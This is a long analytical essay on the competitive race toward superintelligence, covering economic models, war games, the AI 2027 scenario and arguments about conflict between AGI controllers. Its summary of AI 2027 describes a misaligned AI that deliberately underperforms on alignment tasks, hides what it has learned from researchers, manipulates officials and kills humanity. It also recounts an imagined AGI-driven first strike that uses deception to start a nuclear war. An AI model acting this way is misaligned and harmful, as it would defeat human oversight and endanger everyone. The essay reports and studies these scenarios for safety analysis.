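The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Amodei says it encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but Gan's model implies that safety checks alone leave the incentive to race in place. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

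States have therefore led on regulation in the United States. Lotz reports a continuing dispute in Washington over whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei argues federal rules should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also says compliance with AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### Why the companies held back

The leaders may have become more afraid. Amodei urges every leading company to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. Such fear can slow a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Tan's it can do so only with new rules. The events of 2026 do not show which model is right. The companies paused some training after the incidents but kept releasing products. Those releases do not rule out Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms may keep racing even when both would be better off pacing themselves.

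Fear of lawsuits explains OpenAI's pauses better than it explains Anthropic's delay, because OpenAI's agents had already affected other organisations. Anthropic delayed partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had a commercial reason to do this, since a thief who copied the weights could use the model without paying to develop it.

A good reputation also has commercial value. Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it could lead a greedy developer to improve safety even if no law required it. But it works only for practices that recruits or customers can see and value. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want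 to fit in, which could mislead rivals about its importance.

A company's wish for regulation is not clear evidence of concern for others either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed why a firm might race and still sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Such rules would let a leading company slow down without losing its place, and in his September essay Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more cynical. According to Freedom Bunker, he says that strict rules favour companies that can afford large legal teams, and that these companies would end up writing the rules themselves. This could be true even if the rules also made AI safer.

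Some of the timing suggests ordinary business motives. When Altman discussed a voluntary pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Less training could have freed some of that power for customers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. His second appeared eleven days after trading began, and the share price rose about 7 per cent that morning. However, index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

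The delay of Mythos is stronger evidence against pure greed. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by waiting. But a company that released a dangerous model too early could face lawsuits and lose customers, so self-interest could also explain the delay. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without the existing laws or a planned share sale, or if it had been a year behind. The conduct of a few companies over a few months is also too little evidence to predict what they would do if superintelligence were close and the winner might dominate the world.

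Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative. If its safety work is unfinished and a rival has moved ahead, Anthropic would have a strong selfish reason to start training anyway, so a further delay would be harder to explain by self-interest than any of the pauses in 2026.

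## War games and written scenarios

No company has yet had to decide whether to release an AI that could end the race. In a war game, people role-play that decision. A written scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. Both allow behaviour that the formal models exclude. In those models, a developer has a fixed aim and always understands the game it is playing, but a person playing a government can misjudge how close a rival is, offer it a deal, or drop an old policy after losing an election.

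### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to very powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. Some teams played the US and Chinese governments, and others played companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Tencent. In at least 39 of the games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

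Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. These can be almost anything, including a treaty or a cyberattack, and a team can keep them secret. Each team also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree" with four levels. The top level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator then works out what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power.

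A team gains capability by spending research effort or by stealing others' results. It can spend some of its research effort on safety instead, but when it deploys a system at the top level, a dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe. Each team that deploys one rolls separately, and a single failure gives the game a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed only about half the time. As in Gan's model, every developer adds its own risk of an AI disaster.

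### What the players did

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Their players spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but left their own safety work until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

No team delayed deploying a top-level system because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about the risks of AI, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about those risks is common. Since even these players did not wait, competition may be hard for well-meaning people to resist. But they were playing roles, and some may have acted more recklessly than they would in real life.

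Some players paused before anyone had reached the top level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh's model also favours early restraint, but these players were tempted later on by a prize within reach.

The sides agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together in only a few games, and usually at least one of them then cheated. Negotiations in the last turns mostly failed. The best results came when the sides recognised the problem early, built up trust over years and agreed on strict checks. Coordination was also easier when a government had taken control of its own companies, which happened more readily in China.

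In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leading side to stop it from finishing its AI, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement must guarantee each state's independence after the other has built advanced AI. A government that expects to lose its independence may think an attack is justified, even if the leading side's AI is perfectly safe.

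In the games closest to an unregulated race, both governments mostly left the companies alone. American companies then tended to reach the top level first. They often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. Models of competing companies leave out the possibility that a government will use force. A race without rules can still end with a government intervening, possibly with weapons if it has no laws or agreements to use instead.

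### How the rules shaped the results

Some of these patterns follow partly from the way the designers built the game.

| What often happened | Rule that made it more likely |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could respond | New AI products cause problems unless governments act in advance |
| Several teams reached the top level in the same turn | Facilitators sometimes announce a breakthrough that every company can use |
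| Teams stole research and built up their forces | Military, cyber and diplomatic power all count towards winning |
| Someone broke an agreement | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat |

The game also ends soon after the first deployments, so a team that cheats in the final turn has little reason to fear retaliation. Cheating is less attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms expect to keep competing. The game may be more realistic than the model on this point if superintelligence would permanently decide the race, but less realistic if rivals would still have time to respond.

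The three facilitators had helped design Intelligence Rising and wrote up the results largely from memory, with report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They seldom give exact counts, and they did not run a version with different rules for comparison. Players also tended to reject the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, so the games are a poor test of that ending. The games are therefore better evidence of what people might try than of how often they would try it.

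### One decision with two endings

CFG, a think tank in Brussels, started from 25 factors that could affect the course of AI and wrote five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it. In the slowest, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, which does not fit the sharp acceleration Amodei described that September.

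*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a single best guess of events, which splits into two endings at one decision. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, automates its programming early in 2027 and then most of its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of its models but has much less computing power. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI better at AI research than any person. About 300,000 copies of it make as much progress on algorithms in a week as people alone would make in a year.

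Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training has rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, because the trainers can check honesty only in narrow areas. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to it. Weaker AIs that monitor Agent-4 notice that it does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it were holding back on purpose. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but none of this is proof. An employee leaks the evidence to a newspaper, and the government puts its own officials on a committee that oversees the company. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

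In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps building more capable systems. They perform very well in tests, and the government uses them throughout the armed forces and in policymaking. The AI cites the race with China to get people to give it a larger role. Most officials already want to do so, and the AI discredits the few who object. It then directs a rapid expansion of industry. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

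In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts the private link between the copies of Agent-4, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers and contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had learned to interpret the inner workings of AI systems and hidden this from them, so they shut it down.

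They replace it with Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Because of this large alignment tax, OpenBrain begins to lose its lead. The president then effectively closes the AI projects of the five American companies trailing it and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. With the extra computing power, researchers solve alignment and build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. The committee uses its power mostly for good and releases the AI to the public. China's own superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space.

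### What the hopeful ending assumes

A two-month lead is not enough for the slowdown to succeed. OpenBrain spends October training a model weaker than the one it had in September, and DeepCent keeps advancing. The takeover of the other American projects makes up for the lost time. Under a plan officials drew up in August, such a takeover would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10.

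In an unregulated race, no president can do this. The five American companies would carry on, and any of them could overtake OpenBrain or build its own version of Agent-4. A greedy leader that expected this would probably keep using Agent-4, because stopping would certainly set it back and the evidence against Agent-4 was uncertain.

The real US lead over China may be longer than the one in the story. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts it at about four to eight months. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. But Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slowed down alone would therefore have less time before a rival caught up than American companies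 would have if a national rule slowed them all.

The bargain at the end also depends on one side being stronger. Earlier in the story, China's government wants an arms control treaty, but American officials prefer to extend their lead. The later agreement is with China's AI, which accepts a small share because it is weaker. It also has to believe that the Americans will keep their promise once it can no longer resist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues raise the same problem about agreements between states, since the winner could break its word. They propose building checks into the AI systems themselves, which would require rivals to inspect each other's most secret work.

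Solving alignment in this ending means making an AI that obeys ten people. Everyone else then depends on what those people choose, and in the story they choose well. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the group's later work, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend many of the other decisions in this ending.

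### A plausible story and a likely one

Detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. The slowdown ending requires the evidence to appear in time, the committee to vote the right way, the researchers to solve alignment quickly, the government to take over the rival projects, and China's AI to accept a deal. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent.

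The race ending is just as detailed, and the same caution applies to its robots and its biological weapon. But a misaligned AI could take control in many other ways, so takeover in general could be much more likely than this version of it. People could also keep control in ways other than the one in the slowdown ending, so comparing the two stories cannot show which outcome is more likely.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next and drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They found the second ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. This is evidence of what a well-informed group found plausible in 2025, though its members were already worried about AI.

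In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group later found that AI had advanced at roughly 58 to 66 per cent of the pace in the scenario. This is a fairly good result for such an ambitious forecast, but it mostly tests predictions about technology, not whether a frightened committee would vote to slow down. In a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project argues that much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how quickly AI improves itself than on when it starts. If that is right, slow self-improvement would undermine the scenario, even though a late start would not disprove it.

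Scenarios are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the group's method of "scenario scrutiny", which tests a policy by writing out in detail how it would work in practice. A reader can then look for the step that would fail without first deciding how likely the whole story is. The group applied the method in *AI 2040* (July 2026), in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

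### Where the 75 per cent comes from

The AI Futures Project also estimated the benefit of regulation within the United States. In its example, the final stage of development, which Gan borrowed, lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. If the government capped each company's risk, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent, and the United States would still stay ahead of China.

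Under the cap, embedded assessors like the evaluators Amodei proposed would estimate the danger of each company's plans for the coming period. A company over the limit would have to change its plans. It could slow down, withdraw a suspicious model, or switch to a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a government could misuse the system to punish a company it disliked.

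For three companies, the group translates the 40 per cent into an average risk of about 1 per cent per company per month. That is about right if the stage still lasts 18 months, which gives a combined risk of about 42 per cent. If the cap also slowed development by a year, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 per cent, and the average would have to fall to just under 0.6 per cent to keep the total at 40. Both limits are far higher than other industries accept. American aviation rules, which the group cites for comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

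The group did not calculate the 75 and 40 per cent figures but chose them "for the sake of example", as numbers that imaginary assessors might produce. It had spent less than a week on the proposals, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan's model uses both figures as inputs, so it cannot confirm them. The figures also cover only takeover by AI, not war between people or permanent rule by a small group whose AI obeys it.

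## What a solution to alignment changes in the models

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on researchers solving alignment in time, but solutions could differ in several ways. A solution could make AI obey its controllers or act in everyone's interest. It could be free or expensive, and known to one developer or to all of them. It could arrive years before dangerous systems do, or only after companies have begun to use them. The table shows how a greedy developer would likely respond in six cases.

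| Kind of alignment | Alignment tax | Who knows the solution | When it arrives | Would a greedy developer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | Everyone | Early | Yes, because obedient AI is a better product |
| Intent | Smaller than the leader's lead | Everyone | Early | The leader would, but a developer level with its rival might not |
| Intent | Larger than the leader's lead | Everyone | Early | Only partly, or not at all |
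| Intent | None | One developer | Early | That developer would, but its rivals could not |
| Intent | None | Everyone | After dangerous systems are in use | Yes, if it still controls its existing systems |
| Value | None | Everyone | Early | Probably not, because the AI could refuse profitable orders |

The alignment tax can even be negative. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both safe and capable. Customers also want AI that follows instructions, so intent alignment has some of the same appeal. But customers can judge a system only by the behavior they see, so one that behaves well in everyday use but would later turn against people sells as well as a truly aligned one. A greedy developer therefore has little commercial reason to pay for true alignment.

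Safety measures also face obstacles other than the tax. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes the loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one.

### A tax smaller than the lead

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so complete safety costs one point. Suppose a breakthrough lowers this cost to t points. If the leader is ahead by Δ and enmity is e, the same reasoning as before gives the leader's safety level:

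s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/(te).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the original tax leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the tax lowers the chance to 40 per cent. Once the tax is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe without falling behind.

Leads vary, and some are tiny. The next table averages over all possible leads for the case where enmity is 1, μ is 2 and every team knows the others' capabilities.

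| Cost of complete safety | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 points | 23% | 45% |
| 0.1 points | 5% | 12% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from the assumptions. If safety doesn't lower a team's chance of winning, no team gains by cutting it, and complete safety always works in this model. The race still goes on, because the most capable team wins and a team with an enmity of 1 gets nothing if it loses.

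The kind of alignment could also change how much the teams mind losing. A government might accept a rival's victory more easily if the rival's AI would act for everyone, and less easily if it would obey only the rival. The kind of alignment makes no difference to a company that would go bankrupt if it lost. If enmity fell to 0, every team would choose complete safety, even with a high tax.

It also matters who has the solution. If only the leader has it, there is no disaster, because only the winner's AI can cause one. If only the runner-up has it, the runner-up can be completely safe without slowing down, and the leader can stay ahead only by limiting its own safety level to the size of its lead, Δ. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader still prefers to win, even with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.03, compared with 0.1 if it gave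 the leader the solution. A runner-up that is sure to lose could therefore have a selfish reason to share, unless its enmity is 1, in which case it gets nothing either way.

A secret solution reduces risk much less when every developer can cause a disaster. In Gan's model, each of three laboratories contributes a third of the hazard. If one kept a perfect solution secret and the other two did not change their pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 60 per cent.

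### Safety research that keeps up with capability

Fudenberg and Koh represent safety progress as g, the speed at which the safety threshold rises. Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that paces gives up less growth. In the earlier example, increasing g from 0.5 to 0.9 raises pacing firms' profit growth from 2 to 3.6 per cent a year, close to the 4 per cent they would get by racing. The table shows how the two cutoffs change if the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold.

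| Speed of safety progress, g | Only racing below | Only pacing above | Result at a hazard of 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% a year | 5% a year | Only racing |
| 0.75 | 1% a year | 2.5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.4% a year | 1% a year | Only pacing |

The result is less encouraging if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as firms move past the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability. When g is 0.5 in the example, racing is an equilibrium if each year's worth of full-speed progress past the threshold adds no more than about 1 percentage point to the yearly hazard. As g approaches 1, this limit falls towards 0.2 points rather than zero. A firm then gives up very little growth by pacing, but racing also takes it past the threshold so slowly that it adds very little danger.

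A race of this kind is much safer than one with slow safety research. Suppose each year's worth of progress past the threshold adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly hazard. Fifty years of racing would carry a risk of about 71 per cent if g is 0.5, but only about 2.5 per cent if g is 0.99. Faster alignment research can therefore prevent most of the danger for decades without ending the race.

A single breakthrough would instead put the threshold ahead of the firms' capabilities, and they could race safely until they reached it. If the breakthrough were worth one year of full-speed progress, this safe period would last two years when g is 0.5 and ten years when g is 0.9. The value of an early solution therefore depends heavily on whether safety research continues afterwards.

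Safety progress requires no sacrifice from the firms in this model and protects both equally. The model therefore shows what a shared solution without an alignment tax could achieve, but not whether greedy developers would accept such a tax.

### How faster development can use up the gain

In Gan's model, laboratories speed up when safety improves. The table shows the effect of a rule that makes each laboratory use a larger share of its computing power for safety research.

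| Share spent on safety | Share spent on capability research in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Gan's formulas imply that a 25 per cent safety share would have lowered the risk to about 46 per cent if the laboratories had kept capability research at 50 per cent. Speeding up therefore cancels about a quarter of that reduction. It would probably cancel more if the laboratories had computing power left to add, but at a 25 per cent safety share they already use all the rest for capability research and leave none for customers.

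Gan finds a similar effect when safety research becomes more productive. If it produced knowledge twice as fast and the laboratories kept their original speed, the risk would fall to about 32 per cent. Because they race faster, it falls only to 44 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain, so safety research still helps a great deal.

This offsetting effect is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975, for example, that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems in use are just as dangerous as before, because the companies have used the discovery to build more capable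 and riskier systems to outcompete each other.

### A small example

Competition is not necessary for this effect. *Notes on risk compensation* uses a model with a single developer, which chooses a level of capability, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is

e^(−C/S).

The developer gets C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one. Here k is how much better off the developer would be without advanced AI than after a catastrophe. A company with no other business might have a k of 0, because it would be worth nothing in either case.

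The developer does best by choosing C = S − k, as long as this is between 0 and the most it can build, which is 3 in the table.

| Safety work, S | Capability if k is 0 | Risk if k is 0 | Capability if k is 1 | Risk if k is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 63% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% | 3 | 17% |

When k is 0, doubling safety work from 1 to 2 leaves the risk unchanged, because the developer doubles its capability too. When k is 1, the same doubling raises the risk, because a developer that would have built nothing now builds something dangerous. Once the developer has reached its maximum capability, more safety work always lowers the risk.

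Air travel may have followed a similar pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes in total. Later improvements made flying much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

An apparent solution that works less well than developers believe could be especially dangerous. Suppose k is 0 and the developer thinks that others have done twice as much safety work as they have. Unless it reaches its capability limit first, it then chooses twice as much capability, and the risk rises from 63 to 86 per cent.

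### When the offset is large

Risk compensation is strongest when fear of an accident is holding developers back. If they are already building the most capable systems they can, a safer method won't let them build more capable ones. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. Developers who care little about safety may already have reached it, so safety research could help most with the least careful companies. With more careful companies, faster development may offset a small safety improvement, and only a large one reliably lowers the risk.

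A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that AI developers were holding back at all, in which case safety research would be purely helpful. The author agrees that there was little restraint at the time, but expects more as systems become more dangerous. The pauses of 2026 suggest that safety concerns have begun to slow some companies, so developers may now have more caution to give up in response to safety research. The commenter also points out that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. Such research could make developers more careful instead of encouraging them to speed up.

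The offset also depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no offset because luck fixes each team's capability and greater capability adds no danger. Jensen and colleagues include this link in a model where developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Let a measure how quickly safety improves with computing power, b how quickly performance improves, and θ how much each gain in performance reduces safety. For two identical developers, cheaper computing power makes AI more dangerous if

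θ > a/b,

and safer if θ is below a/b. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove it for every case.

If a and b are both one half, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a developer whose system has a 10 per cent risk of disaster doubles its computing power for both safety and performance. The risk falls to about 8.5 per cent if θ is 0.5, but rises to about 13.6 per cent if θ is 2. Extra resources for safety are not enough to reduce the risk if the same resources make the system more capable and that capability is hard to control.

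A developer that is far ahead has less reason to use its savings to go faster. Jensen and colleagues find that giving one developer extremely cheap computing power brings the risk close to zero, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can instead raise the risk. The result depends on the developer wanting capability only to win. If a more capable system were valuable in itself, even a developer with no serious rival might keep pushing for more capability.

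Partial solutions can also change which equilibrium is possible. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's example, better alignment methods reduce the hazard above the threshold from 3 to 1 per cent a year but do not make the threshold rise faster. Racing is then the only equilibrium, so firms that had been pacing safely would begin to run a 1 per cent risk every year. If the firms had already been racing, the same improvement would make the world safer.

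These results don't mean that safety research usually backfires. Modeling Cooperation says that total risk would increase only under restrictive assumptions, and that this is highly unlikely in practice. *Notes on risk compensation* concludes that the offset is probably partial in most cases, because measured safety improvements usually have some effect and people take time to respond to them. Gan's figure of roughly a quarter to a third is illustrative, like the model's other numbers.

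### What counts as a disaster

The hazard in Gan's model covers only misalignment, and Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts in every field. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only disaster is an AI that fails to work safely, so a winner that used an obedient AI to rule everyone else would count as a success. Fudenberg and Koh say that their safety threshold could represent institutional preparedness as well as alignment research, so their disaster could include a war. But solving alignment would then raise only part of the threshold.

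A perfect and free solution would also make Gan's race faster. With no hazard, each laboratory would devote as much computing power to capability research as the model allows, and the final stage would take less than 15 months instead of 18. The speed would be the same even under the common rule, because that rule is based only on the laboratories' own payoffs.

The models therefore support the claim that alignment could prevent people from losing control to a misaligned AI, if every developer that could cause a disaster adopted it. They cannot show whether obedient AI would lead to war, a gradual loss of human influence or permanent rule by one winner. A faster race would leave people less time to prevent these outcomes.

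## Conflict among actors who each control an obedient AI

If every AI reliably obeyed its controllers, nobody would lose control to a misaligned AI, but the controllers could still use their AIs against each other. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that this could easily end in disaster.

### Herd's argument

The argument has five premises:

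1. The first AGIs will follow the orders of the people who control them.
2. None of these people will carry out a pivotal act, so others will go on building AGI.
3. The number of people who control an AGI that can improve itself will keep growing.
4. Whoever attacks first will probably win.
5. Sooner or later someone ruthless will attack, while more decent people are still hoping for peace.

Such a conflict could end in extinction or a permanent dictatorship. In the attack Herd describes, the attacker would order its AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, and use them to become more intelligent and invent new weapons. The AGI might then bomb rival data centres, or use faked messages to trick other states into a nuclear war. Herd compares this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because a loser would have no chance to retaliate.

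After readers commented, Herd changed his mind about the second premise. He came to think the danger would be obvious to the first groups that control AGI, and that they would probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AGI spread, even at some risk. He hopes they would ban further AGI projects worldwide, enforce the ban with as little force as possible and share the benefits. He also thinks a handful of governments that each had a superintelligence could survive for a time, but not indefinitely.

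### Who would control an obedient AI

Herd expects obedient AI because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. He also thinks obedience is easier to achieve than value alignment. This reasoning fits a greedy developer well, but a commenter on Herd's post points out that companies that keep their models private already sell AI that resists some malicious uses. Such a company can keep an obedient system for itself and sell customers a restricted one. The customers then add little to the danger, which depends on how many people can give an AI unrestricted orders.

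That number could still grow quickly. Dozens of companies already trail the leaders, and thieves could copy a leading model. Some developers also publish their models, and another commenter notes that anyone with such a model can easily remove its restraints without making it much less capable.

One proposal for limiting the spread of AGI is to build AI chips that stop working unless an international body regularly renews their certificates. Herd doubts that this would stop a state that possessed the chips, and he expects better algorithms to reduce the number of chips AGI needs. In an unregulated race, no such body would exist.

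The danger might not begin with the first AGI. Early systems may need large clusters of chips to improve themselves, and such clusters are hard to hide. Herd agrees that his scenario requires an AGI that can do without people entirely, which would take robots about as capable as human workers. In 2024 he expected such robots within ten years. He fears that a quiet period before then would make people complacent about letting AGI spread.

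### If a first strike works, so might a pivotal act

Another commenter finds a contradiction between the second and fourth premises. If the first attacker can defeat everyone else and keep them from building new AI, its attack is a pivotal act, so a pivotal act must be feasible. If nobody can stop new AI projects, the first attacker cannot secure its victory either.

Herd replies that a pivotal act may be possible but bloody and dangerous, so decent people would put it off, and someone with fewer scruples might act first. This answer depends on what AI's controllers are willing to do rather than on what AI can do. It works only if the act remains bloody or dangerous enough to deter decent people. If AI made it possible to stop rivals without hurting anyone, decent people would have much less reason to wait.

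Timing could also resolve the contradiction. An early AGI might only be able to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. Such an attempt could fail or provoke a nuclear war. A later AGI might have weapons that make a first strike much more likely to succeed, but by then more people would have an AGI.

Herd's revised view depends on what the first actors to control an obedient AI would do. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that planning a pivotal act harms an organisation, and that successful AI laboratories do not seem to favour the idea. If no one acts early, the rest of Herd's argument depends mainly on whether attackers would have the advantage.

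### When waiting would be too dangerous

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, works out when someone would have to stop dangerous AI before it exists. This would be necessary if at least one form of attack met both of these conditions:

- Attacking is easier than defending, or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources.
- An attacker can prepare cheaply or secretly.

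Tyre illustrates an advantage in intelligence by imagining two AIs that each command a fleet of drones. If the more intelligent one can win with far fewer drones, the defenders' greater resources will not protect them. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, since there is little defence against them except the threat of retaliation, but not the second, because they require scarce uranium and a long, expensive development process. These requirements have helped the world limit them to about nine states.

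If no form of attack met both conditions, many AI systems of similar ability could join to punish any aggressor. Tyre doubts the world will be so lucky. An attacker can choose the weakest front, so defenders have to protect all of them. Even if defenders had the advantage at first, the next generation of AI might invent a weapon that took it away.

A reader of Tyre's draft objected that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to crush it. German submarines also had a great advantage at sea in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre answers that aggressors usually want to take something from their victims, not annihilate them, and that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons. This also limits Herd's argument, because an attacker who wants to rule a country has fewer usable weapons than one who does not care what survives.

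Herd finds support for his view in Steve Byrnes's essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). Byrnes is concerned with a misaligned AGI that attacks without restraint, mainly by setting off a full nuclear war, before people have strengthened their networks and institutions. Herd considers this less likely because he expects AGI to follow instructions and its first controllers to avoid apocalyptic attacks. But the same weak defences would leave people just as exposed to an obedient AGI with a ruthless owner.

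### Whether defence can keep up

More powerful technology does not always favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when both sides increase their efforts. One of their models is about software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can expect to have

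A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed.

| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Further searching helps the defender, because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front and large ones can cover all of it. AI that searches for software flaws could therefore make computers less secure for a while and much more secure in the end. The improvement would come sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

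*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) emphasises that defenders benefit only if they make the effort. If an attacker uses AI to find 90 of the 100 flaws and a careless company finds only 10, the attacker has 81 to exploit. The defender must also find flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern probably does not apply to missile defence, though it may apply to defence against swarms of drones.

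Biological attacks are harder to defend against. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report treats AI's overall effect on the balance between attack and defense as an open question.

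In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) rate biology as strongly favouring attackers and cyberspace as moderately favouring them. For large-scale propaganda and physical attacks, they find the balance unclear or dependent on circumstances. They call these ratings speculative and wrote part of the analysis with AI's help.

Like Tyre, they argue that an attacker needs to win in only one area if victory there is enough to take over the world. If there are ten such areas and defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of holding each one, their chance of holding all ten is only about 60 per cent. However, nobody has shown that there are ten such areas, or even one. A biological weapon could kill a large part of humanity without letting the attacker win, since winning would also require surviving the disease and the retaliation.

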